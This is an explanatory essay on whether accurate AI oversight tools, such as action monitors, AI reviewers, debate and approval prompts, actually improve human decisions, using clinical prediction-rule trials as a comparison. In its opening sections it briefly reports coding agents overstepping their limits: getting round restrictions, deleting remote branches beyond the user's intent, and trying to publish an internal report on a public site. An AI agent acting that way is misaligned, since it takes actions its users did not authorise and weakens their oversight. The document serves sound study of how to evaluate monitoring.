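# Why accurate AI oversight tools may still fail to improve human decisions

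## What is the difference between an accurate oversight tool and a useful one?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something looks wrong. As AI systems have taken on longer and more technical work, the people overseeing them have come to rely on tools, many of which are AI models themselves. Some flag suspicious actions, some critique answers, and some prompt the user for permission before a command runs. Developers mostly report how often such a tool is right, which is different from how well people decide when using it.

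A system that OpenAI built in 2026 has both parts. The company had been internally using an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) that could work unattended for very long periods. After the agent did several things nobody wanted, OpenAI paused access and added a monitor, a program that scores another system's outputs or actions for signs of harm. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor checks the whole run of actions for signs that the agent is getting round a limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and send the user a flag, a signal that a case needs human attention. The user then examines the session and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

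OpenAI tested the arrangement by replaying a small set of situations in which the agent had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity. This is good evidence that the monitor detects bad actions, but OpenAI gives no figure for what users choose to do after an alert. The monitor would score just as well in the replay even if users approved every action it flagged, which would leave the agent as unrestricted as before.

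### What overseers do and what the tools give them

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer, who judges the system's output and can accept, reject or stop it, works in a loop of gathering information, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and checking what the intervention did. Because the goal is to reduce risk, oversight should be judged by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of correct flags does not measure.

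An oversight tool is any aid given to an overseer of AI systems. Monitors are the most familiar kind, and most of the time they flag nothing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage. An AI reviewer checked the remaining 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, leaving three for a person to handle.

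The flagged actions are often hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a code project). The agent listed branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the attempt, and the user had to say what should happen next.

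Critics and fact-checkers give users reasons. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that writes comments on a proposed change to a program, and the programmer decides whether to alter the code. The fact-checker built for *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) breaks a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web, quotes the evidence it finds, reasons about each claim, and ends with a verdict and a confidence figure. A human rater sees some or all of this and then judges whether the sentence is accurate.

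In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters were copies of the same model, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge can question it. Debate is unusual among these tools because it produces no verdict until a judge picks an answer, so any accuracy figure for it depends partly on the judge. Carro and colleagues tested both people and AI models as judges.

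The simplest tool is the approval prompt, which shows the overseer a command and waits for a yes or no, without assessing whether the command is dangerous. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to its August 2026 account, which announced that an automated check would replace the prompts by default on most subscription plans. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Judging them would require knowing how many commands were harmful and how many of those they refused.

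### Measuring accuracy

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier behind that automated check, and they serve well to illustrate the standard terms.

*Sensitivity*, which engineers usually call recall, is the share of harmful cases that a tool flags. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, so its sensitivity was 83%, though with so few cases a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a tool flags anyway, and it was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. Medical papers tend to report specificity instead, which is the share of harmless cases that a tool doesn't flag and would be 99.6% here.

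An overseer looking at one particular flag wants to know something else: how likely is it that this action really is harmful? That is *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose 100 actions in 10,000 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. A monitor with Anthropic's error rates would flag 83 of them, plus about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so two flags in three would be right. Now suppose only 10 in 10,000 are harmful. The monitor flags about 8 of them and the same 40 or so harmless ones, and precision drops to 17%, although nothing about the monitor has changed. In symbols, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

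precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Designers can make a tool more sensitive by accepting more false alarms. The quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, misses only 6.6% of harmful actions but flags 8.5% of harmless ones. If 1% of actions were harmful, an overseer using only that stage would see about ten more harmful actions in every 10,000 than with the full classifier, and some 800 more false alarms. For the code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues did the opposite, giving up some recall to keep false alarms down. They define the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. The programmer does the checking, so even this formula includes a guess about the person using the tool.

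*Calibration* matters for tools that output a probability. A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if a model gives each of 100 cancer patients a 20% chance of residual tumour, about 20 of them should turn out to have one (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*). The fact-checker's confidence figure comes from running it 50 times on the same sentence and counting how many usable runs agree with the majority verdict. Jain and colleagues found this figure fairly well calibrated.

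### How medicine tests a prediction rule

Doctors have had similar tools, called clinical prediction rules, for decades. These are formulas or scores that combine a patient's features into a risk estimate or a suggested action. One rule estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery from the patient's sex, smoking status, history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery, and opioid use after the operation. Assistive rules give only a probability, while directive rules also recommend an action. *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)* (Wallace, Smith and colleagues, 2011) cites the Wells score for blood clots in the deep veins as assistive and the Centor score for sore throat as directive. AI oversight tools can likewise show a risk score or recommend that the overseer block a command.

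The first step in developing a rule is derivation, in which researchers work out which features predict the outcome and how much weight each should have. They do this by fitting a formula to data from patients whose outcomes they already know. The formula nearly always predicts outcomes more accurately for those patients than for others, because it is partly fitted to peculiarities of that group.

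The next stage is therefore validation, which tests whether the rule still predicts well in new patients. Researchers keep the formula unchanged, apply it to people whose data weren't used to develop it, and compare its predictions with outcomes. For example, doctors use the Ottawa Ankle Rules, developed in Canada, to decide who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) tested them on 200 patients at an Iranian hospital. The rules identified all 37 fractures, a sensitivity of 100%. Specificity was 40.5%, so the rules would have spared about 66 of the other 163 patients an X-ray. A rule can also fail validation. Cowley and colleagues mention one for detecting serious bacterial infection in feverish children that performed so much worse on new patients that it was useless for clinical care.

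The third stage is the impact study, which tests whether care improves when clinicians have the rule. In the hierarchy of evidence that Cowley and colleagues reproduce, clinicians can be confident that a rule's predictions are accurate once it has been validated in varied settings, but they need an impact study before they can expect it to improve decisions. Few rules reach that stage, and the results for those that have are mixed.

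*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that "validation" has no settled meaning and that readers may wrongly take a validated model for one approved for clinical use. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI tools. Trębacz and colleagues report what would be called a validation result in medicine: OpenAI's AI reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

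### Why only the impact study needs a comparison group

A validation study compares a tool's predictions with the true outcomes, and each case provides both. For each patient in the Iranian study, researchers could check the rules' prediction against whether the ankle was fractured. They did not need to know how the hospital's doctors would have managed without the rules.

*Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* defines an impact study as one that measures a model's effects on behaviour, health or cost "relative to not using the model". When a clinician consults a rule and sends a patient home, no one can observe what the same clinician would have done with the same patient without the rule, so researchers have to use other patients, other clinicians or other periods for comparison. One trial that Wallace and colleagues describe compared periods. Its tool estimated the probability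 that a patient with chest pain had acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart. In some periods the printer put the estimate at the top of the patient's electrocardiogram, and in others it printed only the standard header.

Figures on how people behave with a tool can look like evidence of impact even without a comparison to people working without it. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers change their code after 52.7% of the comments that OpenAI's code reviewer leaves. This is encouraging and shows that people read the comments, but it doesn't show how many of those faults the programmers would have found unaided. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer finished changes that later needed a bug fix. That is better evidence of impact, though a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

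The gap between the two kinds of study can be written down. Let *s* be a monitor's sensitivity, *h* the chance that the overseer stops a harmful action once the monitor has flagged it, and *m* the chance that she stops one the monitor missed. With the tool, the share of harmful actions stopped is *sh* + (1 − *s*)*m*. Without it she would have stopped some share *u*. The tool's effect on harmful actions is then

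*sh* + (1 − *s*)*m* − *u*

and a validation study measures only *s*. Take a sensitivity of 83%, and suppose that the overseer stops 60% of the harmful actions the monitor flags and 10% of those it misses. She stops about 52% in all. If she would have stopped 40% alone, the tool has helped; if she would have stopped 55%, it has done harm, with the same monitor and the same validation result. A full account would also count the harmless actions that she stops by mistake, with and without the tool.

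Cowley and colleagues make the same point about clinicians. A rule's accuracy is its *potential* impact, which matches its actual impact only when clinicians follow the rule exactly (*h* = 1 and *m* = 0 in the formula). Real clinicians depart from the rule, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse, so the actual impact can be higher or lower than the potential one.

Most published numbers on AI oversight are values of *s* or related measures. They come from careful work and cost far less to collect than data from a trial with human participants. It is still unclear whether a good validation result justifies believing that overseers with the tool will decide better than overseers without it.

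## What happened when validated clinical prediction rules were tested in use?

Researchers have run impact studies on a number of clinical prediction rules. With some rules, doctors ordered fewer tests or prescribed fewer antibiotics, and their patients came to no harm. Other rules made little difference even though they predicted well.

### Most rules never get that far

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* reports that a PubMed search for "clinical prediction model" finds 1,918 articles from 2002 and 26,326 from 2022. Many of those articles won't present a new model, but researchers are still producing far more models than anyone could test in trials. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) says that researchers have formally studied the health effects of only a very small proportion of prediction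 models.

Many existing impact studies can't show what effect a rule had. Ban, Chan and colleagues found 110 impact studies of rules for heart and circulatory disease, and judged that 65 (59.1%) had unsuitable designs (*Design, methods, and reporting of impact studies of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*). *Design, methods, and reporting of studies evaluating impact of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, a 2019 account of the same review, reports that 40 of the 65 compared periods before and after the rule was introduced, without a control group. Another 18 made no comparison, and seven were cohort studies, in which nobody assigns the care that patients receive. Only 35 of the 110 were randomised, and ten more used acceptable alternative designs.

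Of those 45 better-designed studies, 31 had a substantial risk of bias. That leaves 14 of the 110 studies, about one in eight, with a suitable design and no substantial risk of bias. Ban and colleagues matched the better-designed studies with studies of other non-drug treatments and found no clear difference in quality.

Some models are used in patient care before they have even been validated on new patients. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found 56 models in clinical use, only 27% of which had been externally validated.

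### What the randomised trials found

Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, looked for every randomised trial that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. A diagnostic rule estimates whether a patient has a disease now, not what will happen later. From 12,511 titles, they found 27 trials covering 14 conditions, six of which had more than one trial.

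| Condition | Trials | Effect on decisions and care | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 5 | 14% fewer antibiotic prescriptions (95% interval 1% to 25%) | Slightly milder and shorter illness in the one trial that reported symptoms |
| Possible cardiac chest pain | 3 | More early discharges, fewer admissions and fewer heart tests (one trial each) | No difference in deaths or heart attacks after a year in the trial on admissions |
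| Pneumonia | 3 | Fewer antibiotic prescriptions | No difference in unfavourable outcomes |
| Ankle or foot injury | 2 | X-rays for 76% of patients instead of 99% in one trial; no change in X-rays or length of stay in the other | Three late-diagnosed fractures in the first trial, all among patients whose doctors had the rule |
| Appendicitis | 5 | 32% fewer unnecessary operations, but with an interval from 57% fewer to 8% more | No clear difference in perforated appendixes |
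| Fever in children | 3 | No improvement in length of stay or antibiotic use; some change in which tests children had | Little evidence of any difference |

The other trials each dealt with a different condition. Two of them tested Canadian rules that recommended a course of action but left doctors free to disagree. The rule for neck injuries reduced imaging without missing any injuries, but the rule for head injuries didn't reduce CT scans.

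The trials in the table differed in how much freedom doctors had, which affects how to interpret the results. Two of the three pneumonia trials required doctors to follow the rule, so they come close to measuring what the rule would achieve by itself, which Cowley and colleagues call potential impact. Most of the other trials let doctors depart from the rule. In one of the fever trials, following the rule strictly would have put 31% of children on antibiotics, but doctors who had the rule prescribed them for about 42%, almost exactly the same as doctors without it. In one of the chest-pain trials, doctors ordered heart tests for 19 of the 66 patients whom the rule classed as low risk, and none of those 19 had a major cardiac event. If the doctors had followed the rule, 53% of patients would have gone home early instead of 40%. An AI monitor whose user can approve an action despite its warning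 is like the rules that doctors could overrule, so the mandatory pneumonia trials are a poor guide to how much it would help.

The chest-pain results look like the strongest in the review, since Sanders and colleagues rated all three trials at low risk of bias. But each trial tested a rule combined with other changes to care. In one, doctors using the rule also repeated a blood test for heart damage two hours after the patient's symptoms began or the patient arrived, while doctors following the standard pathway repeated it after six to twelve hours. More patients in the rule group went home within six hours, but we would expect that from the earlier blood test alone, so it is hard to know how much the rule contributed.

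Elsewhere the quality was lower. Twenty of the 27 trials had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of the six criteria that Sanders and colleagues checked. Part of this is unavoidable, because doctors know when they are using a rule, and those who expect it to work may behave differently. Nineteen trials also lacked evidence that the random allocation had been properly hidden from the people enrolling patients, although hiding it was possible.

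Only three trials had patients' health as their main outcome. Most measured what doctors did, usually whether they ordered a test or gave a treatment. That is reasonable for a rule meant to spare people unnecessary X-rays, as long as someone also checks for missed fractures, but weaker when the aim is better health. Sanders and colleagues cite an analysis of many trials of diagnostic tests in which a test's effect on doctors' decisions did not correlate with its effect on patients.

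### More prevention, the same nausea

In a trial at the University Medical Center Utrecht, a prediction model changed anaesthetists' decisions in the intended direction, but patients were no better off. Around 30% of surgical patients feel sick or vomit in the day after a general anaesthetic. Preventive drugs called antiemetics cost money and have side effects, so guidelines recommend giving more of them to patients at higher risk. A model that estimates this risk should help anaesthetists decide how many to give.

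The Utrecht team took a model from another Dutch university hospital that had already passed external validation, and adjusted it to their own patients. In the version that Kappen and colleagues give in their 2018 paper, the risk is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

where *z* starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.017 for each year of age. It rises by 0.36 for women, 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or nausea after surgery, 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery and 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic. It falls by 0.50 for smokers and 1.16 for patients who go home the same day. A 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets carsick, and is staying in hospital for abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic has a risk of 77%. For a 40-year-old man who smokes and is having a minor day operation with an intravenous anaesthetic, it's 10%.

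The model was well calibrated after the adjustment, but it was only moderately good at separating patients who later felt sick from those who didn't. Its *C-statistic* was 0.68, which means that given one random patient from each group, it assigned the higher risk to the one who felt sick 68% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other models for nausea after surgery do about as well.

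From March 2006 to December 2007 the researchers ran a *cluster-randomised* trial, meaning that they randomised groups of patients, with each anaesthetist's patients forming one group. Had they randomised individual patients, an anaesthetist who saw risk figures for some might have learned to guess them for the rest. They assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients, and analysed the 57 who had at least 50 patients each, 11,613 in total. Anaesthetists in one group saw each patient's risk on screen throughout the operation, with no advice on what to do about it. These anaesthetists also had teaching sessions and, after a year, a report on how many of their own patients had felt sick. The other group worked as usual.

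Anaesthetists who saw the predicted risks gave more antiemetics (rate ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.6 to 2.4) and matched them more closely to each patient's risk. Yet 41% of their patients felt sick, vomited or needed treatment for it within 24 hours, compared with 43% in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10), where 1 would mean no difference.

The change in prescribing was smaller for the typical patient than the rate ratio suggests. In the raw counts, the average number of preventive measures per patient rose from about 0.66 to 0.75, though the group that saw the risks happened to treat more day patients, who need fewer measures. In earlier trials, antiemetics had cut the risk of nausea by roughly 30%. One extra drug for every ten patients would therefore lower the rate of nausea by a percentage point or so, which would be hard to detect even in a trial this large.

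Weak prescribing is a less convincing explanation for the patients at highest risk. In the top tenth by predicted risk, the average number of anti-nausea drugs per patient rose from about 1.0 to 1.5. If the drugs had worked as well as they did in their own trials, this increase should have cut nausea by around ten percentage points. The rates were 69% among patients whose anaesthetists worked as usual and 68% among those whose anaesthetists saw the predicted risk. Only 861 patients in that tenth had complete outcomes, so the true difference could be several points in either direction, but a ten-point benefit looks unlikely.

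Kappen and colleagues offer three possible causes: the model wasn't accurate enough, the anaesthetists still gave too few drugs, or the drugs work less well in ordinary practice than in trials. The trial could not separate these causes because it tested the model, the doctors and the drugs together. Anaesthetists in the comparison group also treated higher-risk patients more often, even without seeing a risk figure. They gave at least one drug to 25% of patients in the lowest-risk tenth and 77% in the highest.

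*Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with eight of the anaesthetists and a survey of all 57 about how they had used the predicted risks. The interviewees tended to see nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia rather than a major concern, and they mostly decided on prevention intuitively. The model did not help them weigh the drugs' harms. Those who had seen the predicted risks said they used them but couldn't explain how. They expected that they would usually follow a recommendation if they were given one. One senior anaesthetist said, "I administered more prophylaxis and it did not change a thing".

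### Adding a recommendation

The team then tested the same model in the same hospital with a treatment recommendation added to the risk estimate, which turned an assistive tool into a directive one. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, compared 1,483 surgical inpatients before and after the change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients 0.5 more antiemetics, and nausea fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. If 45% of inpatients would otherwise have felt sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 means that 33% would.

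These results suggest that doctors need to know what to do with a risk figure, and the interviews support this. But the second study was a before-and-after comparison, a much weaker design than the trial's, and at least one other thing had changed between the two periods. Of the 42 attending physicians who took part, 34 had been in the first trial and had since learned that showing the risks hadn't reduced nausea. That might well have made them more willing to give the drugs, whatever the screen showed.

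The size of the improvement is also a little surprising. If each drug reduces risk by 30%, an extra half a drug per patient should reduce it by about a sixth. An odds ratio of 0.45 corresponds to a fall in risk from 60% to 40%, which is a third. The interval is wide enough to include the smaller effect, so the difference could be due to chance, but something besides the recommended drugs could also have improved between the two periods.

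Kappen and colleagues argue that the tool probably caused the change, because the change was large and was greatest in the patients at highest risk. That seems fair, but it is less certain that the recommendation was responsible, because no one randomised anaesthetists between the two formats. A recommendation is clearly not enough by itself. In the trials that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, 25 of the 27 tools made recommendations, including all three that failed to improve the care of feverish children.

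### A well-validated rule for feverish children

In one of those three trials, the rule was more accurate than the Utrecht model and nurses mostly did what it recommended. Most children who come to an emergency department with a fever have a virus that will pass, but a few have a serious bacterial infection such as pneumonia. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Model for Febrile Children at Risk* (de Vos-Kerkhof, Nijman and colleagues, 2015) tested a previously validated model that estimates the risk of pneumonia and of other serious bacterial infections. The trial included 439 children at a university hospital in Rotterdam.

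A nurse entered each child's symptoms, vital signs and level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, into a computer. For a randomly selected half of the children, the computer then showed the risks of pneumonia and other serious infections, along with a recommendation. The nurse was to order a chest X-ray before the doctor saw the child if the risk of pneumonia was at least 15%, and a urine test and culture if the risk of another serious infection was at least 30%. Doctors could overrule these recommendations. For the other half, the computer showed nothing and the doctor decided as usual.

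The model performed well on the new patients, with a C-statistic of 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.81 for other serious infections. Staff complied with it for 86% of the children. But doctors were no better at picking out the children who needed tests. Of the children who had a chest X-ray, 60% did not have pneumonia when staff had the model, compared with 57% when they didn't. In each group, two children with pneumonia did not get an X-ray. Children spent about the same time in the department in both groups. With the model, fewer children had a full blood count (14% against 22%) and more had a urine dipstick (71% against 61%), a mix that de Vos-Kerkhof and colleagues count as closer to the guidelines.

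The researchers suggest that experienced doctors may judge these children as well as the model does, and their figures strongly support this. At its chosen threshold, the model classed 30 of the 439 children as high risk for pneumonia. Of these, 12 had it, as did 21 of the children classed as low risk. Doctors working without the model X-rayed 28 of their 220 patients and found 12 of the 14 pneumonia cases in that group. Pneumonia was about as common among the children they X-rayed as among those the model classed as high risk, but the doctors caught 86% of cases and the model caught 36%. This comparison somewhat overstates the doctors' accuracy, because an X-ray is also how pneumonia is diagnosed, although the researchers telephoned families afterwards to pick up missed cases.

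The share of cases that people catch unaided, *u* in the previous section's formula, was already high, so the tool could add little. A C-statistic of 0.83 doesn't measure this, because it averages over every possible threshold, whereas the nurses had to act on one, and it doesn't compare the tool with doctors.

Several features of the trial also made a benefit hard to detect. All the children had the C-reactive protein test before randomisation, so doctors in the comparison group had one of the model's most useful inputs. The same nurses looked after both groups. With only 55 serious infections, the trial was too small to detect a modest improvement in how many the doctors caught. De Vos-Kerkhof and colleagues think the model might help less specialised staff more, which is plausible but has not been tested.

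### Are the rules better than doctors to begin with?

If doctors often judge as well as a rule, many validated rules will add little to their judgment. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies that compared the two on the same patients, giving 46 comparisons across 13 conditions.

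The rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%), and in nine of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed fewer diagnoses in only two comparisons, and it raised more false alarms in both. It missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons, and it raised fewer false alarms in only two of those.

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou conclude that clinical prediction rules are rarely superior to clinical judgment. They also think many of the differences in performance arise because doctors and rules use different thresholds. For example, a doctor who sends nearly everyone for a scan will miss almost no sick patients, while a rule that spares a third of patients the scan will sometimes miss one, even if the rule is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

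A rule can pass validation yet be no better than the doctors it is meant to help, so accuracy may not lead to better decisions. Such a rule could still improve a doctor's decisions if it made different mistakes from hers and she knew when to rely on it. These studies did not test this because they applied the rules separately from the doctors' judgment.

### How often do validated rules fail to help?

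Most validated clinical prediction rules have no impact study, so whether they bring any benefit in use is unknown. *Impact analysis studies of clinical prediction rules relevant to primary care* (Wallace, Uijen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best overall count for those that do. It found 18 studies of 14 rules, 13 of them randomised. Ten of the 18 studies reported an improvement in their main outcome. The other eight did not, which supports the common claim that validated rules often bring no benefit when tested, but not the stronger claim that they usually bring none.

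The successes were concentrated in injuries and chest pain. In five of the six studies on muscle and bone injuries, the rules changed how doctors ordered imaging for ankles, knees and necks, and in both studies on chest pain they reduced inappropriate admissions. Of the four studies that gave doctors a score for a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk, three found no effect on prescribing, referrals or patients' health. One possible explanation is that the injury rules addressed obvious overuse of imaging. In the French ankle trial that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, 99% of patients were getting X-rays without the rule, and doctors mainly needed a good reason to stop. Acting on a cardiovascular score means starting something, such as a drug the patient may take for decades, and leaves the doctor with more to do. This explanation is a guess based on a handful of studies, though it also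 fits the Utrecht trial.

Ten in 18 could be too high or too low as an estimate for validated rules in general. Researchers probably pick promising rules to test, many test rules they developed themselves, and disappointing results are less likely to be published, all of which would make the published record too favourable. On the other hand, counting successes treats a small trial with an unclear result as a failure. Of the five sore-throat trials in the 2017 review, three had prescribing as their main outcome, and Sanders and colleagues report that the reductions in those three were not statistically significant. Pooling all five gave the 14% reduction. The appendicitis trials may be similar, as all of them leaned towards fewer unnecessary operations.

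More recent reviews are no more encouraging, though they cover different tools and settings and so don't directly update these counts. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* rates the evidence on models built into hospital record software as low to moderate quality and calls for more randomised trials. For acute hospital care, *Clinician perspectives and recommendations* cites several recent reviews that found a lack of evidence that such tools improve patients' outcomes.

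If all we know about a rule is that it has passed validation, a reasonable estimate of the chance that it improves its main outcome in use is therefore about half, and lower if that outcome is patients' health. Knowing how doctors perform without the rule would change that estimate a lot. In the Rotterdam trial's comparison group, doctors X-rayed 12 of the 14 children with pneumonia. A study of their unaided decisions before the trial could have shown that they already X-rayed most such children.

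## Do AI tools in medicine and the courts show the same gap?

Most of the rules in those trials were short formulas that a doctor could apply on paper. Researchers have since run randomised trials of software that reads medical images, scans hospital records or generates written responses about a case, with a person still making the decision. Software that marks possible tumours or polyps has clearly helped doctors find more of them. Alerts, language models and the risk scores given to judges have mostly changed decisions a little and outcomes hardly at all.

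### Mammograms and colonoscopy

Computer-aided detection, an older type of software for reading mammograms (the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer), spread through US clinics in the 2000s. A radiologist read the images, looked at the spots the software had marked, and then decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that clinics that adopted the software called back more healthy women without clearly finding more cancers. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues found that US radiologists were no more accurate with it than without it.

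The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) had a much better result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the trial's three analyses, the fullest of which covers 105,934 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI model first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

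With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it (ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.51), and had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The final analysis counted 1.55 *interval cancers* (cancers found between screening rounds) per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). This is good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers, but it doesn't establish that the AI prevented any interval cancers.

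Sensitivity in MASAI rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, mostly because screening detected more cancers. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with the AI it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that would have surfaced years later, which screening is meant to find, but others may never have caused trouble. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the proportion of each is not yet known.

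One reason MASAI succeeded where the older software failed is surely that the software had improved. In Norwegian screening data, the version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, and to 45% of the interval cancers. The AI also had a different role, because its score determined how many radiologists would read each examination, whereas the old software added marks at the end of a reading. Much of the saving in work came from this sorting, whether or not a radiologist trusted the score. But a second reader can't explain the extra cancers, because every woman in the comparison group already had two readers. It seems likely that the software's information made radiologists notice or act on things they would otherwise have passed over.

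*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway them. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading.

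Radiologists may well need protection from wrong AI advice. Sánchez reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a real product would, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the readers would have done without any. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

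Results like these are compatible with MASAI's, because a tool can mislead people on the few cases it gets wrong and still help overall if it is right often enough about cases they would have missed.

The other strong results come from colonoscopy. The software highlights possible growths on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel, and the doctor decides what to do about them. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it. The gain came mostly from adenomas under a centimetre across. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured how many people later developed cancer.

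### Alerts for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. Doctors often overlook it because it causes no symptoms. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

The alert used a fixed rule rather than a learned model. It fired when a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, met the standard definition of the condition, so it was almost certain to be accurate. It also seemed likely to provide a lot of new information, because earlier studies had found that hospitals recorded the diagnosis for fewer than half of the patients who had the condition.

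When a clinician opened a patient's record, the hospitals' computer system randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. For half of the patients, the alert appeared to every doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant who could write orders, with links for recording the diagnosis and ordering tests. For the rest, the system logged the alert without showing it to anyone. Over 21 months it generated 226,316 alerts, including the hidden ones, or about 37 per patient.

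Clinicians responded only slightly to the alert. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% without it. Within a day, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for intravenous fluids, compared with 34.8% in the other group, and slightly more had urine and creatinine tests. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13).

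At the two non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alert (59, or 15.6%) than without it (33, or 8.6%), while there was no sign of harm at the four teaching hospitals. The difference could be due to chance. It is based on 765 patients, the researchers separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results, and the changes in care that they recorded don't appear to explain the deaths. But they had planned to compare hospitals before switching on the alert at either of these two, and a near-doubling of deaths is hard to dismiss. Wilson and colleagues call for more rigorous testing of the alerts that hospitals already use.

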